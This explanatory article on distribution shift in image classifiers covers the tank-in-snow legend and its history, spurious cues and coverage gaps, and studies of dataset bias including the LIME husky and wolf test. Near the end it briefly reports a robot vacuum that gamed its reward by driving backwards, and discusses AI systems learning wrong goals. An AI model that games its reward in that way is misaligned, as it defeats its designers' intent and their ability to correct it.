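# Distribution shift in image classifiers: tanks in snow and changes of season and light

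## Distribution shift and the three ways snow or light can defeat a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tank" or "no tank". To build one, engineers collect photographs, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. The training distribution is the population of labelled images from which that collection was drawn. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the images the classifier is used on. Snow on the ground, a low winter sun or a move from desert to forest can each cause a shift, and a classifier that was nearly always right on its developers' photographs may then fail on scenes that a person finds easy.

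Tanks are the usual example, partly because of a story from the early days of neural networks that is probably a legend, and partly because Project Maven, a US military programme, had to process images of snow in Ukraine after training largely on desert imagery.

### Fitting a classifier and testing it

Write x for an image, y for its label and f for the classifier. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on each mistake; the simplest one is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training looks for the f with the lowest average loss over the n training images:

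(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that training minimises the average loss on the training images as a substitute for the expected loss over the whole population of images, which nobody can compute. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula doesn't refer to tanks, so the classifier can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average.

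A low average could also come from memorising the training images, so developers shuffle the collection, train on most of it and measure accuracy on the rest. This is called a held-out test. It usually assumes that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the training images, as Modas (2022) explains in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*. Shuffling makes this assumption true, but it also limits what the test can measure. If every photograph in the collection dates from July, the score estimates accuracy only on other July photographs, and two classifiers can earn the same score even if one would be far less accurate in January. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling itself is a problem, because it destroys the record of how the images differ from source to source, which is the information that would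 separate a stable feature from an accidental one.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images of the same sort but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fitted the original images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on similar images could have told them apart. The tank story describes a similar failure. In one version reprinted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the network sorted every held-out photograph correctly and then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own trials. A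 shifted test, which uses images collected under other conditions, can tell such rules apart.

### What can change between training and use

Statisticians describe a collection of labelled images by a joint probability p(x, y), the chance of drawing image x together with label y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference in this probability between training and use. The joint probability can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

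In covariate shift, the image distribution p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the right label for a given image, stays the same. Tanks may now stand on snow instead of sand, but a careful person would label each picture as before. In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, while the images within each class look the same. For example, half of the training photographs might show a tank, compared with perhaps one in a thousand frames from a patrolling drone. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If an army decided to count self-propelled guns as tanks, pictures of those guns would need a different label.

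Researchers don't use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found contradictory published definitions of covariate shift. Most require p(y|x) to stay fixed, but one requires it to change.

No method can handle every distribution shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats", so nothing in the pictures would reveal the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore focuses on stating and testing assumptions about the shift rather than looking for an algorithm that works under every shift.

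Snow looks like covariate shift, which should be the mild case because the correct labelling rule stays the same. The textbook correction gives each training image the weight p_use(x)/p_train(x), so that images typical of the new conditions count for more. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the weight becomes infinite where the training set has no such images, so reweighting desert photographs can't make up for a lack of snowy ones.

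A second difficulty is that whether p(y|x) has changed depends on what x includes. If x is the whole photograph, snow does not change p(y|x). If the classifier has in effect reduced the photograph to its brightness, the probability of a tank given that brightness can change completely, even though no picture's label has changed. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) shows formally that a model can pick up spurious features even when only p(x) differs between training and the ideal distribution. Identifying which distribution changed therefore classifies the shift but does not explain why the classifier failed. To explain the failure, it helps to ask what went wrong with the evidence.

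### A spurious cue, a coverage gap, or lost information

Suppose a photographer shot the tanks during winter exercises and the empty range the following summer. Snow is then a spurious cue, because it correlates with the label "tank" in the training images but not in general. A classifier that relies on it will miss tanks on grass and report tanks in empty snowfields. To test for this, a researcher can cut a tank out of a snowy image, paste it onto grass without changing the tank's pixels, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Another good test is to see whether the classifier reports a tank in an empty snowfield. Pasted images look a little odd, which is itself a distribution shift, so the background swap should include a control in which the tank is pasted onto a different patch of snow.

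Now suppose the photographer worked only in the desert and took as many pictures of empty desert as of tanks. The background doesn't predict the label, so the classifier has no reason to use it. But the classifier has never seen whitewashed armour, or a hull with snow along its upper edges, and hasn't learned that these are tanks. This is a coverage gap, meaning that the training images rarely or never contain the condition. The test is to retrain the classifier with winter images of both classes. If accuracy on other winter images recovers, those images already contained the evidence needed to recognise a tank.

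A coverage gap does not always lead to failure. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, distinguish conditions that are scarce in training from those that are absent, using the example of animals photographed only at certain times of day. For the absent case, they require the training data to include at least two values of the attribute, so that a model has a chance to learn that the attribute does not matter. A classifier that has seen tanks on sand, mud and forest floor might treat snow as one more kind of ground, but Arjovsky and colleagues see no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect success outside the range of the training images.

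Snow can also remove the information a classifier needs. In a whiteout, or when a drift has covered the vehicle, photographs with and without a tank may be practically identical, in which case no training set will help. Showing the same images to people is a way to check for this. If they find the tanks easily, the information is there and the classifier is at fault. Otherwise, the remedy is probably another sensor or vantage point.

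When people can't recognise the object in an image, that is strong evidence that the information has been lost, but not quite proof, because classifiers can use fine patterns that are almost invisible to the eye, as Geirhos and colleagues note. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) points out that human labellers fall back on context when the object itself is blurred. A viewer may therefore answer "tank" because of track marks in the snow without seeing the tank itself.

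Retraining on winter images of both classes also leaves the cause of the errors unclear. The new images fill a coverage gap, but they also break the link between snow and "tank", so they would fix errors caused by a spurious cue as well. Only the background swap can distinguish the two causes, and it should be done before retraining. Several causes can also affect the same photograph.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes correlation shift, where a feature occurs in both sets of images but its link to the label changes, from diversity shift, where a feature occurs in only one set. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction. The two kinds of shift correspond fairly closely to the spurious cue and the coverage gap. The scheme leaves out lost information because Ye and colleagues assume that the features that determine the label are observable in both sets, which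 fails in fog.

There is also a way to apportion a drop in accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, call the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q, and construct a shared distribution S, made up of the inputs that are common in both. With R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the expected loss on input x under each, the total increase in loss is

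(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is large when the new conditions bring more of the hard but familiar cases, which calls for reweighting the old data. The second measures a changed relation between input and label, which calls for new labels or new input features. The third measures poor performance on inputs that training rarely or never contained, which calls for new examples. A coverage gap falls in the third term. A spurious cue can show up in the second, provided the analysis uses the classifier's internal features instead of raw pixels, which the method allows. A whiteout that never occurred in training would also fall in the third term, but collecting more examples would not help, so human viewers are still needed alongside the calculation.

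### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how a spurious cue can outweigh a real one. Half of the training photographs show a tank. The classifier can use two cues, shape and brightness, which are independent given the label. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs. Brightness agrees with it in 98%, because the photographer happened to shoot nearly all the tanks on bright days.

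By Bayes' rule, the evidence from the two cues adds up in log-odds. Each cue contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its accuracy to its error rate, positive if it points to "tank" and negative if it doesn't. Shape contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20, and brightness contributes ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 = 3.89. When the cues disagree, brightness outweighs shape by 1.69, or odds of 49 to 9. The best possible classifier therefore always gives the answer that brightness points to.

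Now take it to a place where brightness agrees with the label only half the time and shape is as reliable as before. The expected counts per 1,000 photographs are these:

| | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 882 | 450 |
| Shape right, brightness wrong | 18 | 450 |
| Shape wrong, brightness right | 98 | 50 |
| Both cues wrong | 2 | 50 |
| Correct answers by following brightness | 980 | 500 |
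| Correct answers by following shape | 900 | 900 |

The classifier scores 98% on a held-out test but only 50% in the new place, which is chance, while shape alone would still have given 90%. Yet it solved its training problem correctly, because no rule based on these two cues can beat 98% on the training distribution. Forcing it to use shape alone would have lowered the held-out score by eight points. The example also shows why the symbols mislead. If a photograph has the shape of a tank and the brightness of an empty scene, the chance that it shows a tank is 16% in training and 90% in the new conditions. When x consists of these two cues, p(y|x) has changed drastically, though nobody has relabelled any pictures.

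Arjovsky and colleagues measured much the same thing with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to be classified as low or high. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so that the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time, and then tinted each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment (a set collected under one set of conditions), 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test.

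In real photographs, the shape of a tank usually determines the label completely, as Ahuja and colleagues say of most datasets labelled by people. Brightness then adds no information, and a classifier could ignore it without losing accuracy. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied easy tasks of this type in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found that ordinary training can still leave a classifier dependent on the background.

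A toy model from Ahuja and colleagues shows how the harm can stay hidden in training. Each cue is 0 or 1 in training, and the classifier answers "tank" when the weighted sum of the cues exceeds half the total weight. With a weight of 2 on shape and 1 on brightness, it makes no training mistakes, because shape alone determines the answer. If sunlit snow then raises brightness to 4, the sum for an empty field is 4, above the threshold of 1.5, and the classifier reports a tank. Many choices of weights fit the training images perfectly, but only those with no weight on brightness are safe at every brightness.

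### Why this is not overfitting

An overfitted classifier has learned accidents of individual training images, for instance that the photograph with a scratch in one corner shows a tank. Such accidents do not recur in the held-out images, so accuracy is high in training but poor in the held-out test, and the developers notice. The held-out test does not expose the brightness rule, because the rule is also right for 98% of the held-out images. More photographs from the same source will reduce overfitting but will not correct the brightness rule, because it would be right for 98% of those too.

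A slower form of overfitting can escape notice when researchers tune their models against one public test set for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had happened with ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and split the change in error into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the two distributions, and sampling chance. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which chance could explain about one. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation is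 a difference in distribution, even though the replication was designed to avoid one.

The new photographs had not lost information either. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, found that trained human labellers were equally accurate on both test sets, while every model did worse on the new one.

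## The 1960s tank photographs and the story told about them

Many versions of the tank story are set in the early days of neural networks. Engineers at Philco-Ford, an American electronics company, did carry out a project on tanks in aerial photographs at that time, for the US Army in 1962 and 1963. One of them, Laveen Kanal, published the method with N. C. Randall in 1964 and recalled the work in the foreword to a 1991 book. The writer Gwern Branwen, who searched for years for the story's source, quotes Kanal's recollections and more than twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

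### How the Philco-Ford system worked

The Army needed a machine to screen reconnaissance film so that its interpreters would have to look only at frames likely to contain a target. T. J. Harley, Kanal and Randall explained their approach in a 1968 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. A typical frame covered a square of ground 1,000 feet on a side, divided into a million picture elements of one square foot each. The machine had to check every element for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, so each frame gave it six billion chances to raise a false alarm. The engineers wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames, which meant fewer than two in a trillion decisions. They warned that even 99.9% correct recognition usually shows that a technique does not suit the problem.

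The system's basic part was the threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a set value. The engineers divided the area of a target, about 12 by 25 elements, into small overlapping blocks and gave each block its own unit. Further units combined the blocks' outputs into a decision. This arrangement needed less data, which mattered because pictures of enemy vehicles were scarce. A unit for a block of 5 by 6 elements has 30 weights, and with 27 blocks the final unit has 27, so the engineers estimated that the task was about as hard as fitting one unit with 57 inputs. A quadratic formula for the whole area, which also assigns a weight to every pair of elements, would have needed nearly 45,000 weights.

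Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known neural network of the period, learned through small corrections after each mistake. Kanal's group instead calculated its weights directly from the statistics of the sample pictures, because it saw no benefit in going through a fixed set of pictures repeatedly. Either method would pick up a spurious cue such as brightness.

The preparation of the images did offer some protection. The engineers used a Laplacian, an operation that replaces each pixel with a measure of how far it differs from its neighbours. In its simplest form, it adds up the pixels above, below, left and right, and subtracts four times the pixel in the middle. Here is a patch in which light ground (60) meets the dark side of a tank (20), with the same patch under two changes of brightness:

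| | Original | 50 added to every pixel | Every pixel doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 60, 60, 20 | 110, 110, 70 | 120, 120, 40 |
| Middle row | 60, 60, 20 | 110, 110, 70 | 120, 120, 40 |
| Bottom row | 60, 60, 20 | 110, 110, 70 | 120, 120, 40 |
| Laplacian at the centre | −40 | −40 | −80 |

At the centre of the original patch, the Laplacian is 60 + 60 + 60 + 20 − 4 × 60 = −40. Adding 50 to every pixel raises both the sum of the four neighbours and the amount subtracted by 200, so the result stays the same. On bare, even ground the Laplacian is zero at any brightness.

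Stronger sunlight multiplies the light from each surface, as in the last column. This changes the size of the result but not its sign, so a threshold at zero would still produce the same black-and-white picture. The darkness of developed film also varies roughly with the logarithm of the light that reached it, which turns the multiplication back into an addition. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 1962 report by Harley, Bryan, Kanal and others, which gives as a reason for the operation that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". Kanal and Randall used the operation to reduce their photographs to two values, and Branwen doubts that their system could have learned overall brightness.

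But a Laplacian preserves edges, including those of the hard shadows that objects cast under a clear sky, so a system trained on the processed pictures could still, in principle, tell a sunny day from a cloudy one. Branwen notes, however, that the photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude, beneath any clouds, and in similar, perhaps controlled, lighting.

Kanal remembered that the project had been unclassified, but that the method worked well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports. The group couldn't publish its results, and the money it had expected went to a rival team working on optical filters. Kanal was not a neutral witness and gave no figures, but the Army would have had little reason to classify a system that didn't work.

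He does not say whether anyone tried the system on photographs from another season. The test plan in the paper that Agrawala reprinted would not have required it. The engineers calculated that a system that finds 59 targets in a row has shown with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of targets, because a system with a detection rate just under 95% would find 59 in a row only about one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The plan called for real imagery that the designers had not used but set no conditions on season, weather or place, so a system could have passed on summer photographs alone.

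### Fredkin's remark from the audience

In the early 1960s the computer scientist Edward Fredkin ran a company in Los Angeles that worked on digitising images, partly for military customers. In February 2013 he wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who had retold the tank story, to say the story came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training "a random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end he stood up and said the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them from a cloudy one. He suggested the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

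If Fredkin remembered correctly, someone publicly suggested in the early 1960s that the net might have learned brightness. That does not show that it had, and Fredkin did not say that anyone checked. Branwen takes this as a sign that nobody ever confirmed the suspicion, since Fredkin knew the small field well and would presumably have mentioned it.

In Branwen's reconstruction, the speakers were Kanal and Randall, who couldn't answer the question on the spot. People who repeated the question turned the possible flaw into an actual one, and secrecy then kept the engineers from correcting them. The guess is plausible, but Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the company. "Random net" is also an odd description of a system whose designers laid out its blocks in a regular pattern and calculated its weights. It fits Rosenblatt's perceptron better, since he wired part of that machine at random.

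### How the story grew

The oldest printed version in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* dates from 1992, some thirty years after the Philco-Ford work, though one man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart told the 1992 version in an article called "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do". In their version, the army photographs a wood without tanks on a cloudy day and with tanks on a sunny day. A perceptron learns to sort the pictures, including some it has not seen before, but fails completely on new pictures from the same wood. The article calls this a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, from the same year, omits that word, and the story reads as history.

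Later versions of the story added numbers and officials. Neil Fraser's 1998 version has 200 photographs, half of them locked in a vault for the final test, and a suspicious Pentagon that orders a fresh set. Yudkowsky's 2008 version is nearly the same, but he says he has never found an original source. Both versions reverse the weather, with the tanks photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

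Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different explanation in a 2011 interview. He said that a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, so that one set of pictures came out slightly darker, and that the researchers realised this within hours. Just before this, he told a similar story about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores himself and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart, and his friend confirmed it. His account of this spurious cue is first-hand, but he named no person, place or date for the tank story.

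Some versions involve a change of season or terrain as well as light. In Gordon Rugg's textbook *Using Statistics* (2007), NATO researchers train a network to tell NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks, and it fails in front of the officers who were to fund the next stage. The NATO tanks had been photographed in the Arizona sun and the Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppes in gloomy winter weather. Place, season and light all correlate with the label, so the network could have used the ground or the shadows as easily as the brightness. If it used brightness, it would classify any tank on a dull day as Warsaw Pact. Rugg says the story is probably an urban legend.

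In 2015 an anonymous Reddit user recalled an account from the 1980s about missile seekers, the devices that guide a missile to its target. In this account, the US Army had good results with NATO tanks in northern Germany and shockingly bad ones elsewhere, because the seekers were responding mainly to the trees. Other vehicles in the same forests scored nearly as high as tanks, while tanks on desert ranges didn't register. Even if this happened, the evidence would not quite support the explanation. A seeker that had learned to recognise vehicles in general would also give high scores to trucks in a forest, and it might miss tanks in the desert because of a coverage gap, with no tanks against sand in its training data. The account includes no test on a forest without vehicles, which would show whether trees alone produced high scores.

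### The case that it is a legend

Branwen first argues that the story is poorly sourced. Writers who cite anything cite a recent retelling, usually by Dreyfus, that leads to no earlier source. Many repeat the story while saying it may be apocryphal. As early as 1994, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira asked readers of an online digest on computer risks whether it had really happened, and the earliest sources Branwen could find still don't settle the question.

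The versions also contradict each other on almost everything. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The photographs come from satellites, aircraft or the ground, and show American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cutouts. The network responds to clouds, shadows, the time of day, trees or film development. Someone notices the error within hours, or an army discovers it when its robot tanks start firing at everything. In Blay Whitby's version, the network even detects a tank completely hidden behind a sand dune, which delights the younger researchers. It can do this because the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch. Branwen compares these features with those of urban legends, which typically have a moral, a respected institution and a friend of a friend as the source.

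The contradictions show that tellers invented details, but they don't show that the story is false, because real events collect invented details too. Some retellings describe a famous husky and wolf classifier as an accident, although its makers trained it badly on purpose. The lack of a primary source is stronger evidence against the tank story, particularly after so many people have looked for one. It would be stronger if the work of the period had been public.

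Branwen considers whether the story came from some other military project, but argues that such projects should have left reports and that tanks do not seem to have been a major concern of early neural network research. Declassified documents weaken this argument. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) found that the CIA's photographic interpretation centre secretly studied the perceptron from 1963 to 1966, which no publication had mentioned before. A 1966 contract document he quotes lists four other target-recognition machines, including a "Tactical Target Recognizer" for the Army, and reports serious deficiencies in every system so far.

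Another group's tank experiment survives in *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a report that the US government released in 2005. The group trained a system to distinguish tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects. On images it had not seen in training, it recognised 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, or 84.3% overall. These figures imply that about five in six of the test images showed tanks, so a system that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. The experimenters suspected "over-training", because they had kept adjusting the weights until no errors remained, even on very poor examples. Their backgrounds included snow-covered ground, but they did not mention snow or sunlight in their explanation. The failure looks like ordinary overfitting, which a standard test on unseen images revealed.

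So the story has more possible origins than Branwen allowed for, and secrecy could have hidden a real failure. But none of these documents describes a failure like the one in the story, and the only project anyone has linked to it used a method designed to discard brightness. The most likely origin is still a sensible question that turned into an anecdote.

### What Dreyfus and Yudkowsky used it to prove

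The Dreyfus brothers asked what makes a generalisation correct. They argued that when a net gives an unexpected answer, one could equally well say that it has been using a different definition of the class all along. People agree on which definition is reasonable because they have similar brains and upbringings. A net would therefore need the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and "socialization" to generalise as we do.

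The first step is sound, and the network that sorted stars and moons by their position is a clear example. But the conclusion goes well beyond it. The army only had to photograph the woods with and without tanks in both kinds of weather to stop a net from sorting them by the weather. It did not have to give the net a human upbringing. A defender of the Dreyfuses could reply that the people who plan the photographs are then supplying the common sense, and that they can't think of every irrelevant difference in advance. Minsky's version illustrates the difficulty, since few people planning a photographic survey would think about differences introduced in the darkroom.

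Randomising guards against differences that nobody has thought of. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, learned this from a project on recognising 54 classes of insects, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. His student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to use them to tell the classes apart. If the students had photographed the specimens in random order, the bubble patterns would not have matched the classes, even if nobody had noticed the bubbles. This works without the net having any sense of what matters, which is hard to reconcile with the Dreyfuses' conclusion. But randomising only breaks up accidental links, and can't fill gaps in what the photographs cover.

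Yudkowsky used the story to illustrate that training examples do not determine which concept a learner acquires. In his version, the network classifies all 100 held-out photographs correctly. A network that had memorised its training photographs and was guessing on new ones would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of doing this, so the test rules out memorising. But, as with the stars and moons, it does not distinguish a tank detector from a cloud detector. This follows logically whether or not the story is true, but how often learners actually settle on an unintended concept is an empirical question that a legend can't help answer.

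He also used the story in his writing on global risk to warn against giving an advanced AI its goals by training it on examples. In the story, the Pentagon discovers the mistake by trying new photographs, and the only loss is a wasted project. The warning assumes that an AI with the wrong goals would be more dangerous, which would be true only if nobody discovered the mistake in a similar test before the AI acted on those goals somewhere that mattered.

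### Branwen's argument that the danger is overstated

Branwen agrees that datasets can mislead a network, but thinks that the tank story exaggerates the problem. He argues that a modern network would be unlikely to learn mere brightness, partly because developers often standardise the pixel values of their images before training. In a 2017 discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, commenters objected that the usual procedure subtracts the average of the whole dataset from each image. Suppose that sunny photographs have an average brightness of 150 and cloudy ones 90. Subtracting each photograph's own average would bring both to 0, but subtracting the dataset's average of 120 leaves them at +30 and −30, as easy to tell apart as before. One commenter added that developers may want to keep this information, since some classes do appear more often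 in dark images. Branwen replied that standardising each image separately still seemed to be common.

Developers also brighten, darken and recolour their training images at random, which should make overall brightness a less reliable cue. Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and tend to respond to edges and local patterns. These are good reasons to doubt that such a network would simply measure the total light, but it might still respond to the weather, because shadows and patches of snow have edges too, and changing a photograph's brightness does not remove them.

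Branwen puts more weight on pretraining. Someone with a few hundred tank photographs would normally start from a network already trained on over a million images in a thousand classes. Those images come from so many people, places and cameras that no single trick would work for all the classes, and fine-tuning on a small collection is unlikely to erase what the network has learned about shapes. The network is therefore unlikely to become a brightness detector, but it will also have learned features for sky, grass and snow, and fine-tuning could use those.

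He also expects developers to notice the mistake, because they can map which parts of an image influence the answer. In a test of one such tool, Picasso, covering the sky in a photograph of a tank made no real difference to the network's answer, but covering the treads did. One commenter had used a similar technique on a self-driving toy car and discovered that the network was steering by the lights overhead instead of the lanes. The technique revealed that a modern network was relying on the wrong cue, but only because the builders had thought to look. Branwen answered that the car would have failed anyway, since it had no training in recovering from its own errors. He may be right, but the network had still learned to steer by the lights.

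His claim about brightness was only that a network would be unlikely to fail "in this exact way" after a normal training process. Another commenter thought the discussion of modern networks was beside the point, because people tell the story as a reminder to check what a model has extracted from its data. The story would serve that purpose equally well if the cue were shadows instead of brightness.

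More broadly, Branwen thinks wrongly specified goals are more dangerous than biased datasets. Better data can correct a biased dataset, and the system's own mistakes help to provide that data. If the goal is wrong, more data doesn't help, and a better algorithm only optimises the wrong goal more effectively. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

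Dataset bias and wrong goals are different problems, but Branwen's ranking of them is harder to defend. He argued that if dataset bias were so serious, people could point to plenty of ruined systems instead of repeating a fiction. But he wrote this before the war in Ukraine provided field evidence about snow, and armies rarely publish their failures. His own list of more or less real cases includes the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which trained on Russian tanks and then sought out Russian tanks in battle, apparently because of the smell of the fuel. His evidence on wrong goals also consists largely of anecdotes, many from games and simulations, so it can't show which problem is more common in practice.

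A biased system can correct itself only if someone finds its mistakes and supplies the right answers. With a screening machine like the one Philco-Ford had in mind, the interpreters would look only at the frames it selected. They would see every false alarm but not the tanks it missed, so those tanks would never become new training examples.

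## Classifiers that read the background, 2011 to 2020

The tank story includes no measurements. Between 2011 and 2020, computer vision researchers measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on photographs from outside the collections they were trained on, and how much their answers depend on the background. The error rates describe the models of that decade, which are old by the standards of 2026, but the testing methods are still useful.

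### Naming the dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to tell which of twelve object-recognition datasets an image came from, a game they called Name That Dataset. They used 1,000 images from each dataset. On new images the classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images. The task should have been very hard, because most of the datasets' compilers had tried to make them as varied as possible.

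Part of the explanation is that some collections contained mostly city scenes and others mostly countryside. To remove that difference, Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five collections and repeated the test. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

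A collection's recognisable style does no harm if a car classifier ignores it. To find out whether classifiers do, Torralba and Efros trained one on each of six image collections for "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) and tested each classifier on all six. Their measure was average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. Each test had 50 car pictures and 1,000 others, so a random ranking would score about 5%. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own collections and 27.5% on the other five.

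Comparing a single pair of collections can mislead. The classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4% on ImageNet's own test images to 36.0% on the PASCAL collection, a drop that Branwen cites as an example of dataset bias. But a classifier trained on PASCAL scored only 35.2% there. PASCAL's pictures were harder, and training on ImageNet instead of PASCAL did not lower the score on them. The overall averages avoid this problem because every collection's test images count equally in both. Caltech-101 exaggerates the difference, since its classifier fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, but without that collection the average still falls from 44.6% to 24.7%.

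*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* interprets these results optimistically because no classifier dropped to near zero on another collection. But the right floor for comparison is 5%, and the Caltech-101 classifier scored 7.5% on SUN09 scenes.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including spurious cues. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a classifier could find boats by finding water, unless its training set includes plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. They couldn't test this directly, but they tested car detectors, which must locate the car in the picture, against background scenes pooled from all six collections. The SUN09 detector's score fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, apparently because it mistook some of the unfamiliar scenery for cars. The score of ImageNet's detector, which was trained against more varied scenery, did not fall.

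Coverage gaps were another cause. If the only cars in a collection are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable method will learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car. Compilers also disagreed about labels. The halved scores therefore probably reflect both spurious cues and coverage gaps, but this design can't measure how much each contributed.

### The husky and wolf classifier

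In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin planted a single cue in the training data, so that they knew what the classifier had learned before anyone else examined it. They hand-picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's pretrained Inception network. Early-layer features mostly describe colours, edges and textures, which probably made snow easier to learn than the shape of a muzzle. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light patch at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

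The purpose was to test LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME needs no access to the classifier's inner workings, only to its answers. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. Write z for a copy, z′ for the list of ones and zeros that marks which patches remain in it, and f(z) for the probability of "wolf" that the classifier gives it. LIME then looks for weights w, one for each patch, that minimise

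Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)²

Copies closer to the original count for more, through the factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the copy's influence fades with distance. Only a limited number of patches can have a non-zero weight, which keeps the result short enough for a person to understand. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation.

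Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the animal and the snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the whole photograph, 0.85 with the animal greyed out, 0.20 with the snow greyed out and 0.15 with both greyed out. The formula 0.15 + 0.05 × animal + 0.70 × snow reproduces all four numbers, so the snow has fourteen times the weight of the animal. The method is called local because the formula holds only for variations on this photograph. The classifier as a whole may be far too complicated to describe with such a formula.

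Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME's patches can't explain a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. This limitation matters for the tank story because overall brightness would also be hard to recognise in a map of patches.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right but mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then the researchers showed the same pictures with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three independent readers judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

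| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

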